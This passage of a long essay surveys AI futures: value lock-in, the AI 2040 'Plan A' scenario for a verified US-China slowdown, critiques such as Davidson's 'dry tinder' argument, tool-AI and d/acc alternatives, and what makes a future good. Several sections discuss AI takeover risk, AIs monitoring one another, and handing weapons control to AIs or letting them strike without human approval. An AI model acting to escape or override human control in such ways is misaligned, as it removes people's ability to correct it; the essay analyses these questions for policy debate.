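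This pressure is now weak. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) notes that economic growth has outpaced population growth, and that people's preferences about having children do not maximise their number of descendants. Evolution takes many generations to change such preferences. A computer can copy a mind made of software in moments, so selection among digital minds could be much faster.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out one version of this in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that engineers scan human brains and run them as software, producing emulated minds, or "ems". Suppose an em costs $5,000 a year to run and its job pays $60,000 (both figures are invented). Somebody will make another copy that does the job for less, and this will continue until pay falls close to $5,000. An em that insists on long holidays then can't pay for its hardware. Most of the ems that remain are copies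 of a few very productive people willing to work most of the time. Hanson doesn't consider this a catastrophe, since most people in history lived near subsistence and still valued their lives.

*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers a worse possibility, that competition could keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating every form of being that people care about. For example, uploaded minds might replace their own parts with more efficient standard modules until the result did excellent work but was no longer conscious. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of mind prosper. A world government might, for instance, tax minds that do nothing but work and subsidise the others.

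Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* distinguishes two problems that such stories often mix up. The first is an arms race in which both sides would rather spend less, so a reliable agreement helps them both. The second is a competitor that likes the race, against which agreements are no use. Carlsmith, a philosopher, gives the example of "locusts", minds that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A person who wants to cure diseases can match most ruthless rivals, even a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, because both begin by gathering resources and differ only in how they use them. But a locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else couldn't copy that, and would have nothing to offer the locust to make it stop. Honesty, caution and the need to protect fragile human bodies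 could also be handicaps in such a competition.

Stopping locusts would mean preventing anyone from creating them or letting them grow powerful, which might require enforced limits on reproduction, technology or space travel. Carlsmith finds this frightening, but he thinks the best futures would need a lot of this control. He also concedes that a locust world might not be worthless, because building spaceships takes intelligence, and consciousness might come with intelligence.

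A reader of Carlsmith's talk thinks it overestimates the danger from locusts. The reader puts the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 percent, so leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20 percent. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about how wars in space would go. If defenders do have the advantage, it would protect everyone from locusts, but it would also make the first division of the stars permanent.

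A singleton, Bostrom's term for a single authority at the top of the world order, could restrain competition anywhere in the world. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to, but that it could be good, bad or neutral. It would also be a tempting target for a coup, because whoever captured it would have no rivals left.

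### Why lock-in might fail

Holden Karnofsky argues that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names this kind of lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik explains why it could be hard for a civilization to keep its goals from changing. A plan for an AI-enforced constitution assumes that engineers can find an AI's values in one place, then copy and check them. But the behavior of an economy or a brain depends on many competing parts, and a future society of AI systems may work the same way. Engineers can also change software far faster than evolution changes brains. AI could make values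 drift faster than they do now unless somebody works hard to prevent it.

Self-improvement also makes an AI's goals harder to preserve. If each upgrade had a one in a million chance of corrupting the goals, for example, they would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a million upgrades and practically no chance of surviving a billion. An AI could avoid this by proving that every new version kept the old goals, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could do this for systems as opaque as today's. The proof is even harder when the new version is smarter than the one checking it. A world government could avoid many of these risks by not upgrading its enforcer, while a country with rivals might have to upgrade or fall behind. Tomasik's objection is therefore much stronger when several powers compete than when there is only one.

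Enforcement can also fail all at once. If every soldier is a copy of the same AI model, a trick that makes one disobey may work on the whole army. Human soldiers don't all fall for the same trick. Restoring the original model won't help if it had the flaw from the start.

Predictions of permanence have usually been wrong. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. Tomasik notes that almost every political institution that once seemed robust was eventually destroyed, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, and he thinks it would be very surprising if the values that lasted were those of people in the twenty-first century.

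That record justifies initial scepticism, but none of those regimes could copy their founders or program their soldiers. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces around unpredictably and then settles in a slot. Even a small chance that AI makes regimes more stable can greatly raise the odds that one lasts for a very long time. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a regime will always face a 1 percent yearly risk of collapse, and sees a 10 percent chance that AI lowers that risk to 0.01 percent. She should then give the regime about a 9 percent chance of lasting a millennium, nearly all of it from the case in which AI lowers the risk.

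### When an early decision has unusual weight

MacAskill thinks we can predictably improve the far future in ways other than preventing extinction. Some people who care about the far future disagree, because they expect the effects of anything else to fade over time. MacAskill looks for effects that meet three conditions: history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably makes the future better or worse.

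He also thinks extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he considers it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Human extinction would therefore leave this part of the universe without a civilisation only about a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5), and preventing it would mainly affect who lives here. To decide how much that matters, people have to judge whether a human civilisation would be better than its replacement, just as they would when comparing an American-led world with a Chinese-led one.

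MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, which measures how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. These estimates are his own judgement, and he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen.

An early decision is unusually important only if lock-in is likely and people can influence what becomes permanent. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of lock-in this century, and a treaty would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points if lock-in happened. The treaty then raises the chance of a good long-run future by 3 points, which matters a great deal to anyone who cares about later generations. If the chance of lock-in is one in a thousand, the gain is only a hundredth of a point, and the treaty's effects on people alive now may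 well matter more. If nobody can tell whether the treaty would help or harm, the expected gain is zero however likely lock-in is.

Influence also depends on when lock-in happens. Tomasik thinks values could drift so far before then that people today would find them almost completely alien. Present decisions would then have little predictable effect on which values are locked in. MacAskill gives an example of how an early decision could still matter. America's founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, with amendments, for more than two centuries. If the United States is the first to build superintelligence and sets up AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have liked, even though they had no idea such machines were possible.

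## AI 2040 and other scenarios written as recommendations

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which governments deliberately make the most important decisions about AI before a bad outcome can become permanent. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The story begins in a world much like AI 2027's, but superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The announcement, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents the story as a recommendation, not a prediction, under the subtitle "The least bad plan we currently know of".

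*AI 2040* makes one deliberately unrealistic assumption, which is that the American government makes only good decisions. Every other country in the story follows its own interests and thwarts America whenever it benefits from doing so. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text and so isn't an independent judge, explains this rule in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). At best, a story written this way can show that good decisions in Washington would be enough, given how others would probably respond. It can't show what will happen. Alexander also hopes people will use Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A.

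### A deal between rivals

In the story, 2027 and 2028 look much like 2026, with richer AI companies and better assistants that still need people to manage them. By the 2028 election, AI is the main issue, and the new president has five plans to choose from. Kokotajlo goes through them in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

| Plan | What the American government does |
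| --- | --- |
| **D** ("default") | Lets the companies race, and puts AI in charge of research, factories and weapons |
| **C** ("burn the lead") | Regulates AI, but delays it by no more than a few months so that China can't catch up |
| **B** | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time |
| **S** ("shut it all down") | Agrees with China to stop creating new AI systems, while existing ones stay in use |
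| **A** | Agrees with China to carry on slowly and in the open |

In the team's short scenarios for plans B, C and D, negotiations between the United States and China fail because the United States won't let China verify its compliance, and China won't sign without verification. Under Plan A, the United States allows verification and China agrees to the deal. Chinese leaders share some of the American fears about AI, and they are also behind in the AI race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

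The agreement in AI 2040 is designed for governments that expect each other to cheat. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to its buyer. Most existing chips sit in enormous data centres, and inspectors can trace most of the rest through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, while 80,000 Hours gives about 99 percent. The chips then go to data centres that the other side's inspectors may enter.

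The first three of the agreement's four principles are to buy time, open up research, and spread the best AI across many companies and countries. To buy time, governments ban an intelligence explosion, and AI keeps improving at roughly the pace of the past two decades. To open up research, companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train models, including the values they train into them, while customers' conversations stay private. The third principle largely follows from the first two, because laggards can catch up when the leaders publish their methods and can't race ahead.

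The fourth principle is reversibility, which means that each side should be able to destroy whatever the other has built since signing. Computing power keeps accumulating during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be faster than the one the deal had stopped. In the scenario, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada, so neither would have to bomb the other's territory.

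Kokotajlo has since changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too.

### A slowdown with 80 percent growth

In the early 2030s the two governments raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. Around 2035 they stop raising it, at the point where AI systems match top human experts in nearly every profession. The companies would otherwise have reached that level in 2030. The scenario relies on secure data centres, AI systems that monitor one another, and several years of research by the expert-level AIs to make later systems trustworthy. If that research fails, the pause can continue.

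Alexander explains why the plan isn't simply to wait fifty years. Arms agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in 2026. A government that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might build something dangerous with them in a little over a decade. Chips and methods also improve, and once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no inspector can keep track. While the world waits, it also still faces the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which safe AI might reduce.

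Most people living through this slowdown wouldn't recognize it as one, because the economy would still be growing very fast. AI workers do what people do but cost less, and their number can double once or twice a year as factories make more chips and robots. When they outnumber human workers, the whole economy starts to grow nearly as fast as their number does. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, American output grows by a bit over 80 percent a year from 2033 until 2039. A reader of the announcement quotes a footnote in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. The two figures are roughly consistent. Growth of 80 percent a year multiplies an economy by about 61 in seven years, so to grow 200-fold over the decade, it would have to more than triple in the three years before.

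In this scenario, the countries limit economic growth to about one doubling a year. If the United States instead grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years, and China might fight to prevent that. The countries let robots and computing power at most quadruple each year, confine AI-run industry to special zones under joint inspection, and sell permits to firms. In 2032, the United States is allowed 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs around $200,000.

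Most of the permit money goes to American adults as a citizens' dividend. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, so nearly everyone depends on the dividend. In Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* it starts at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040, but Alexander has it starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. These amounts take into account a steep fall in the price of anything robots can make, so they don't indicate what other things, such as a house by the sea, would cost.

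The payments are more plausible than they seem if the growth happens. For example, selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost $12 trillion. By 2040, paying each adult $10 million would cost $2,700 trillion, which would be 45 percent of the American economy if it had also grown 200-fold from about $30 trillion. That is close to the half of all output needed to restore workers' old share of income in the earlier example, where that share collapses. Plan A would therefore come close to preserving people's share of spending as well as their living standards. The review considers growth of 30 to 60 percent a year more likely, which would leave much less to distribute.

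A job gives people more than money, as Daniel said about his imagined future of public incomes. Kokotajlo expects the decade to be "bewildering and scary", with ideologies that AI helped to invent replacing the old political factions. He also shares Drago and Laine's worry about governments that don't need their citizens' work. Open research and competition among many AI suppliers would make it harder for a company to manipulate voters in secret, but neither would give voters new power over the government that pays them. The plan's best answer to that worry is its timing, since Americans would win the dividend in the early 2030s, when most of them would still have jobs and could put pressure on the government by refusing to work.

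### What happens in 2040

In AI 2040, governments transfer some of their sovereign powers to AIs once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, which the authors guess could be around 2040. The AIs control things like nuclear missiles, while people still decide ordinary policy. A president would still set taxes, but if he tried to stay in office by force, the AIs controlling the weapons would refuse to help him. The authors believe that by then, badly behaved people would be a greater danger than the AIs.

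*Plan A by AI 2040* observes that the team seems careful not to claim the transfer would be wise. Like the AI-enforced constitution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described, the transfer would be very hard to undo unless people had included a right of recall. Amodei, who would not give up self-determination for any amount of security, might well reject the transfer even if it worked.

Superintelligence follows soon afterwards in the story, but Alexander says AI 2040 uses that date for the sake of the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it. The superintelligent systems then help governments decide what to do with the rest of the universe. That part was moved to an epilogue to avoid putting off readers in Washington.

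### The authors' own odds

AI 2040 gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. Together, these figures imply about a 4 to 17 percent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but recommends it because he thinks the other options are worse.

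According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team also estimates about a 10 percent chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal dissolves or seriously degrades by then.

That last number is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15 percent. He thinks that under present conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. If a broken deal restarted today's race, a 50 percent chance of breakdown would by itself imply more than a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. His figure makes sense if many breakdowns are mild, or if they happen after researchers have learned how to align the AIs. Different members of the team may also have made the two estimates. Either way, the plan's success depends heavily on what happens if the agreement fails. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by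 a co-author of the plan, lists this and secret projects as the plan's two main risks and describes this one as the more underrated.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson thinks a failed deal could be worse than no deal. Plan A holds back software while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then fills its streets with wooden towers to study the fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then speed up as follows:

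| If the deal breaks down in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **2030** | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
| **2033** | 100× | 25× | About 15 days |
| **2040** | 10,000× | 625× | About 14 hours |

Software adds to the problem because companies may keep inventing and publishing algorithms that regulators consider too dangerous to use. Anyone who cheated could then adopt years of forbidden improvements at once. More countries and companies would also be able to cheat, and a government that suspected its rival of planning to cheat would be tempted to act first.

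AI 2040 proposes to deter cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's chips stop working unless they regularly receive an encrypted message from the other country. If China catches the United States cheating, it stops sending the messages and destroys the American data centres in Mongolia. If China cheats, the United States can do the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada.

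Davidson doubts that China would catch the cheating within hours and that it could then destroy the data centres before American troops arrived to defend them. Above all, he doubts that China would want to. Nuclear deterrence keeps the peace because each side fears that the other would strike back. Here the same fear would protect the side that cheated, because China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own. It would also fall further behind. In the scenario's 2040, China has 20 percent of the world's computing power and the United States 35 percent. But the machines that both sides keep in storage, out of each other's reach, are split in the same ratio as computing power before the deal, when China had 8 percent and the United States 80. Retaliating would therefore take China from roughly half of America's computing power to a tenth.

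The strikes would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which could quickly rebuild the data centres and which make up most of the physical economy by 2040. Davidson notes that the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied Washington out of export controls that threatened only some of its sales. He suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the strikes without human approval. That might make the threat believable, but it would also give machines some sovereignty years before 2040.

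How much this matters depends on the risk without a deal. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone loses little if it happens 100 times faster. But if the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented a sudden explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was supposed to remove. *Plan A by AI 2040* replies that speed may affect the risk less than what people know about alignment when the explosion starts, and that they would know more after several years of research. That is a fair answer if the deal breaks down in 2039, but a weak one if it breaks down in 2033, when the world would have 100 times the computing power and only three more years of knowledge.

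Davidson would reverse the plan at first. Governments would stop building data centres and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. He isn't sure this is safer, because software is easier to steal than a data centre, and getting more out of a fixed number of chips may require models whose reasoning people can't read. But if it went badly, governments could still build more data centres, while nobody would want to demolish ten years' worth of them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends more computing power, but only if countries prepare in advance to destroy it.

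### If AI progress is slower, or the plan is wrong

Plan A is meant for a sharp takeoff, in which AI goes from helping researchers to surpassing every human institution within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one. If they are right, the two governments would be inspecting each other's data centres and capping robots to prevent something that wouldn't have happened anyway. Alexander accepts this, writing that if AI brings only a few useful innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. That understates the harm of a mistake, since a treaty could delay good medicines even if AI progress is slow. METR's findings at Anthropic make a sharp takeoff look somewhat more likely than it did when the scenario came out.

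Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that Plan A leaves too little room for trial and error. Aviation became safe because many airlines and regulators tried different things and copied what worked, but two governments that move a single ceiling together can run only one experiment. Kokotajlo replies to this kind of criticism that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He expects people to muddle through, and thinks they will do it better if they have worked through the possibilities beforehand. Alexander adds that the authors would recommend going faster or slower if the evidence changed. However, the part of the plan in which companies publish their algorithms is hard to adjust, because a government can lower a ceiling or destroy a data centre but can't make a published algorithm secret again.

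Somebody also has to decide when to move the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half of an agreement because it has no real decision procedures. The governments can see and destroy each other's computers, but the plan doesn't settle how they resolve a disagreement. *Total research transparency would be nice* offers a partial answer, which is that open research is itself the main way of deciding on rules, since everyone argues from the same evidence. Shared evidence would help with a dispute over whether a model is dangerous, but it would help less with robot quotas, because each country has an obvious reason to prefer a different rule. *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that a quota per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while a quota based on existing numbers would preserve it.

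### Who owns the stars, and who rules on Earth

In the epilogue, everyone gets a ticket to a share of the reachable universe, which they may keep or sell, and slavery and torture are forbidden everywhere. An equal division sounds generous because the Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars, more than ten for each person alive.

The division wouldn't stay equal for long. Many people have no use for a distant star and would sell, and with billions of tickets on the market the price could be low. If tickets sold for $10,000 each, to invent a number, a billionaire who spent $1 billion would own the shares of 100,000 people. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suspects, the billionaire's successors could keep them for as long as the stars last, and the sellers' descendants would have no second chance. Someone who thinks people may do as they like with their property will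 see nothing wrong with this. Those who object could make the tickets impossible to sell, or grant leases that expire, so that later generations can divide the stars again. The authors treat the details as a sketch, and think people would in practice leave much of the question to AIs with better philosophical judgement.

Inequality on Earth begins sooner. Benzinga reports that the US government in the scenario also pays adults in other countries, except China, an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. The American dividend is about 38 times as large at first and 100 times as large by 2035. Everyone becomes richer, but how much richer depends increasingly on their nationality at the time of the deal.

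Bans on slavery and torture would need enforcement over enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that news of a conquest might take millions of years to reach the neighbouring galaxies. It proposes putting superintelligent surveillance on every spacecraft before it leaves. Settlers could then build almost any society they liked, but they could never remove the surveillance.

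Plan A also leaves autocrats in power. China's leader keeps control of ordinary policy after 2040, and each country may build its own values into its AIs or leave the choice to companies and individuals. An AI that refuses to take part in coups would protect dictators as well as elected presidents from their generals, so it matters a lot whether the AI would help a dictator put down a popular revolt.

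Davidson also worries that the deal could fail and China could win the race that follows. Plan A would by then have given China the best American algorithms and a much larger share of the world's computing power. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably make one man dictator of the world. Even so, he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises this one. Another possible defence of the plan is that China would never sign an agreement that required its government to give up power, and that without China there is no agreement. This is a good reason to accept the bargain for ten years, but a poor reason to make it permanent.

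### What the plan costs

Nobody in the scenario gets to use superintelligence in the 2030s, and sick people might die waiting for cures that it could have found. But Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and Alexander promises accelerationists a cure for cancer by 2035. AI companies give up their trade secrets and much of their market share, the United States gives up its lead, and both governments give up the right to run large data centres in private.

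Several critics think ordinary people would lose their privacy too, and have called the chip rules a "global panopticon". Alexander disputes this in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He has the stronger case for the 2030s, because the inspectors would monitor industrial data centres rather than people's homes. But if chips improved until a dangerous AI could run on a home computer, enforcing the same agreement would require far more intrusive policing. *AI 2040* gives this as one reason not to prolong the pause.

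### Two paths that avoid superintelligence

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, published two other hopeful scenarios in 2025 under the title *AI Pathways*. Plan A leads to superintelligence after a long pause, whereas the Foresight scenarios are about how much of the benefit people could have without building it.

In the first, developers build powerful tools with limited agency. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued for a similar path in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He distinguishes between an AI system's intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts how proteins fold is highly intelligent in one narrow field and acts only when asked. A system with high levels of all three properties could replace people and resist them, so Aguirre would allow any two but not all three. A hospital could have an AI that finds tumours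 better than any radiologist, and another that drafts letters to patients, but not one that runs the hospital.

People would have to give up convenience on this path. An assistant that books flights, pays for them and deals with the airline when they are cancelled is more useful than one that only lists them. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would beat tools both for this reason and because a system that can choose its own experiments learns faster. A company that kept to tools would lose customers to one that didn't, and a country would face the same pressure, so the path probably needs an enforced agreement much like Plan A's. The path has also become harder to take since 2025, when developers could still have left most agents unbuilt. Models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, so those companies would have to give up something they already rely on.

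The second Foresight scenario depends on decentralised defensive technology, often shortened to d/acc. The term comes from *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filters and ultraviolet lamps that stop infections, software that is harder to hack, and systems that let users with opposing views correct false posts together. A society that is hard to attack has less need for a powerful authority to keep everyone safe, and many groups can develop AI in their own way.

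People on this path give up the option of stopping everyone at once, so they would have to rely on their own defences while neighbours run AI systems they consider reckless. Kokotajlo thinks that well-funded defenders can handle most misuse except biological weapons, where one attacker with a good pathogen might defeat any number of vaccine laboratories. Better air filters would reduce the attacker's advantage, but a city would need them in millions of rooms to protect against a single release. Defences against people would also be of limited use against a superintelligence that somebody builds anyway.

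Buterin seems to accept this. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if things became dangerous. One version would require large AI computers to receive weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. Although Buterin is the leading advocate of decentralisation, his proposal is nearly the same as the one in Plan A. The main difference is who should control the shutdown mechanism.

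## What would make a future good

In the Plan A scenario, by 2040 cancer is curable and each American adult receives a dividend of $10 million a year but probably has no job. The journalist Kelsey Piper doesn't find futures like this very appealing. Her 2026 essay "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?" supposes that AI goes well. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, the political commentator Hanania (2026) quotes her complaint that futurists imagine output growing a hundredfold or more and yet "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". She thinks AI that powerful should let people build a world they are eager to live in. Hanania replies that humans were never in control and that people should stop demanding the impossible.

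That is hard to dispute as a description of most people's lives. A French peasant in 1340 had no say in the king's wars and could not stop the plague that came eight years later. But peasants in large numbers had some influence, because kings needed their taxes and needed their sons as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will take away this kind of influence. People also sometimes get things that nobody alive has ever had. In 1960 nobody alive had known a world without smallpox, and by 1980 the disease was gone.

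The fact that people lacked control in the past also doesn't answer Piper's complaint about having little to look forward to, because having control and having something to look forward to are different things. A child on the first day of the summer holidays looks forward to a great deal despite controlling almost nothing, and the owner of a failing shop may dread going to work even with full control of the business.

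This dispute mixes five standards that are worth separating. Wealth is what people can afford, and purpose is having something to do that matters. Self-government is people's power to make and change the rules they live under. Equality is how evenly wealth and power are spread, and variety is the range of lives people can lead. A future can do well on one of these standards and badly on another.

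| Imagined future | Does well on | Does badly on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wise AI rules, pays everyone the same large income and holds no elections | Wealth, equality | Self-government |
| All countries ban any AI better than that of 2026 | Purpose, self-government | Wealth |
| A world democracy votes to impose one way of life on everybody | Self-government, equality | Variety |
| A million communities each live by their own rules, some rich and some destitute | Variety | Equality |

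### Whether abundance is enough

In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian translation of his *New York Times* essay, Klein uses a thought experiment to set wealth against self-government. He imagines a red button that, if Americans press it, moves China so far ahead that they can barely follow what happens at the frontier of science and politics. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy, wonderful entertainment and drugs for low moods, and they may never have to work again. They can't undo the decision. Klein thinks technologists are offering much the same bargain, with AI in China's place.

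The button combines two losses that don't have to go together, the loss of first place in the world and the loss of self-government. Danes don't lead the world in science or arms, and few of them seem to mind, but they do elect their own government. An America that only lost first place would be in a similar position. If the new power also governed Americans, they would lose much more, and entertainment wouldn't give them back a say. Somebody could refuse rule by China and still accept rule by AI, reasoning that a foreign government has interests of its own while an aligned AI wouldn't. That position is reasonable, but it depends on the AI staying aligned after people have given up the power to correct it.

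The wealth may also take a long time to arrive. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is more reasonable. At 15.4 percent, the rate in Anthropic's "extreme" scenario, an economy grows a hundredfold in about 32 years. At 4.5 percent, that takes about 105 years, so the people facing Piper's problem would mainly be people who haven't been born yet.

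*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) points out that economists who study AI nearly always ask how much it could raise productivity but seldom ask what the extra productivity would be for. We can't answer the second question with GDP. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell accepts that people in richer countries usually live better, and that people today live better than their ancestors. But he thinks that, given two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower growth.

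GDP tracks prosperity well when people have the same tastes and divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Otherwise it can mislead. Suppose the richest 1 percent do half of all spending, mostly on space travel, and everyone else buys food and housing. On the first path, space travel becomes 10 percent more plentiful each year and nothing else improves, so GDP at first grows by about 5 percent a year. On the second, food and housing grow by 6 percent a year and space travel stays the same, so GDP grows by about 3 percent. The second path is better for 99 percent of people, even though GDP grows more slowly.

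Equality can also fade after a fair start. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* discusses the argument that once capital produces everything, wealth will belong to those who save most and invest for the long run. Even if every family starts with the same fortune and nobody cheats, a difference in growth rates compounds into a large gap, as it does between the countries in *AI 2040*.

Whether it matters that some people are much richer than others depends on what the extra money can buy. *A future where everyone is okay* describes a world without dementia, cancer or hunger, where anyone who wants to can live like a billionaire. Machines could give everyone a billionaire's house and doctors, but not a billionaire's influence over senators, because that influence depends on other people having less of it. So a society that wants to allow large fortunes has a reason to stop money from buying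 political power.

### Purpose when machines do everything better

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for in a "solved world", where technology is about as good as it can get and society runs well. The loss of jobs is the easier problem, because people are good at finding things to do. Klein observes that nobody in past farming societies could have foreseen podcasting as a full-time job. But Bostrom argues that many leisure activities would lose their point as well. Someone who runs to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and someone studying Italian could have a machine write it into their brain. Shopping makes little sense if an AI knows your taste better than you do, and a robot might calm a baby faster than a devoted father can.

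A purpose that depends only on the result disappears in this world, but one that includes the person's own effort survives. Someone who wants malaria gone has nothing left to do once machines have eliminated it, and should be glad. But people still climb Everest on foot, even though a helicopter landed on the summit in 2005, because they want to have climbed it. Millions of people still play chess, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Bostrom calls purposes that people set themselves in this way artificial, and he thinks a solved world would have plenty of them.

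Not everybody finds it satisfying to pursue something that machines do better. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost to a computer in 2016 and retired in 2019. He explained that even if he became number one, there was an entity he couldn't defeat. Ordinary chess players never expected to be the best in the world, so they lost little when computers surpassed the best humans. People whose purpose was to go further than anyone before them are in Lee's position.

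Mathematicians may be joining him. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, an English summary of Klein's essay, OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts with solutions to nearly 400 hard mathematical problems. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 1,000 members, responded, "Mathematicians did not want this work done." A mathematician may want to know whether a theorem is true, to be the person who proves it, and to understand why it holds. Once a machine has proved the theorem, she can learn that it is true but has lost the chance to be the one who proves it. The machine can also help her understand the proof, but it can't understand it for her, so she still has that reason to do mathematics. People could also agree not to look at the machines' answers, though this would feel less like exploring than like doing a crossword with the solution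 printed on the back page.

Some purposes come from other people. If a girl wants her father at her school play, a robot can't take his place, because she wants him there. The same is true of promises to the dead and religious duties that a believer has to perform in person. Bostrom expects such ties to give people real reasons to act even when machines do everything better. These purposes are also much less artificial than the goal of a game such as golf, since the father didn't invent his daughter's wish to give himself something to do. But they depend on other people still wanting human company, and would disappear if everyone came to prefer artificial friends.

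Self-government might also give people a purpose. If citizens decide what their society should be like, an AI adviser can't replace their judgement, because a choice that an AI makes for them is no longer theirs. Under Klein's bargain, people would therefore lose one of the few serious purposes they could have in a solved world.

People in such a world could also have far more pleasure than anyone has now, which Bostrom thinks matters a lot. To test whether pleasure could be enough, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experiences she likes, such as writing a great novel, while she floats in a tank. He expected that most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they would want to write the novel rather than just feel that they had. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to suppose that they were already in such a machine and could leave, and about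 half chose to stay. So people may refuse to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already have.

The same attachment could lie behind the worry about abundance. One reader of *the other side of the tidal wave*, a gloomy post about AI, suspects the post of it, and notes that it would read nearly the same if it were about the industrial revolution, although most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in 2006. Anyone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad should ask whether a change in the other direction would be good. We could make the world need more human work by scrapping tractors and washing machines, but hardly anyone wants that. So anyone who thinks it would be bad for the world to need less work has to explain why the present amount is about right.

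Piper's side can answer that tractors left people with other work that needed doing, while the worry is about a world where nothing needs doing. Reducing necessary work could be an improvement even if eliminating it were a loss. Daniel, who objected to a life in which nobody needs your work, could agree with this without wanting to go back to washing clothes by hand.

### Letting people choose their own communities

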